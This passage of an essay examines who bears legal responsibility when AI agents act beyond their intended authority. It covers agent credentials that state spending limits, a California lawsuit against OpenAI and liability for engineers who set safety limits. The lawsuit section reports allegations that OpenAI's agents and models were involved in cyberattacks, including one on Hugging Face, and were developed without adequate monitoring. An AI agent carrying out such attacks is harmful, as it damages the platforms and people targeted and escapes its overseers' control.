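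An airline that could read this credential would know about the £200 limit, so Alice could more easily refuse to pay £260. But if she typed £2,000 by mistake, the credential would make the wrong limit look official. A register can show who is responsible for a limit, but somebody still has to notice that the limit is wrong. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential binds a principal when it misstates the authority they meant to grant. They have not yet run the experiments that would show whether their design reduces harm.

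#### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including one on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about their safety.

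No court has ruled on these claims. If California wins, a developer could be liable for failing to restrict or monitor what its agents do, even if it didn't intend the harm. But the complaint concerns models that OpenAI was itself developing and testing, so the case may do little to clarify how to divide responsibility when one company builds a model and another gives it too much authority.

### Where the author of the rule fits in

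Gillespie makes the specifier responsible for safety, but none of these laws imposes a duty on someone for having written a referral rule. They impose duties on people because of the positions they hold, such as commander, remote pilot, company director or nominated individual. The US market access rule similarly requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls, whoever chose the limits.

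The engineer who sets the limit is often an employee. Under ordinary negligence law in many countries, an employer is liable for careless work that its employees do as part of their jobs. The employer also usually has more money, so victims have little reason to sue the engineer. An outside supplier is more exposed to claims, because it may be liable for a defective component or have agreed by contract to cover its customer's losses. But a contract can also cap what the supplier pays, in which case most of the cost of its mistake falls on the customer or the customer's insurer.

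Even the British driving law, under which a nominated individual can go to prison, makes that person responsible for safety information, not for the choice of limit. Suppose an engineer sets a car's transition period at four seconds because the product manager wants fewer long warnings. If the company reports the figure and its test results honestly, nobody commits the information offence, and the regulator has to notice that four seconds is too short.

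There are good reasons not to make the engineer personally liable. A rule often has several authors, and fear of prosecution could discourage them from admitting that a limit needs to change. But if a company pays compensation without finding out why it chose four seconds, it may use the same figure in its next car.
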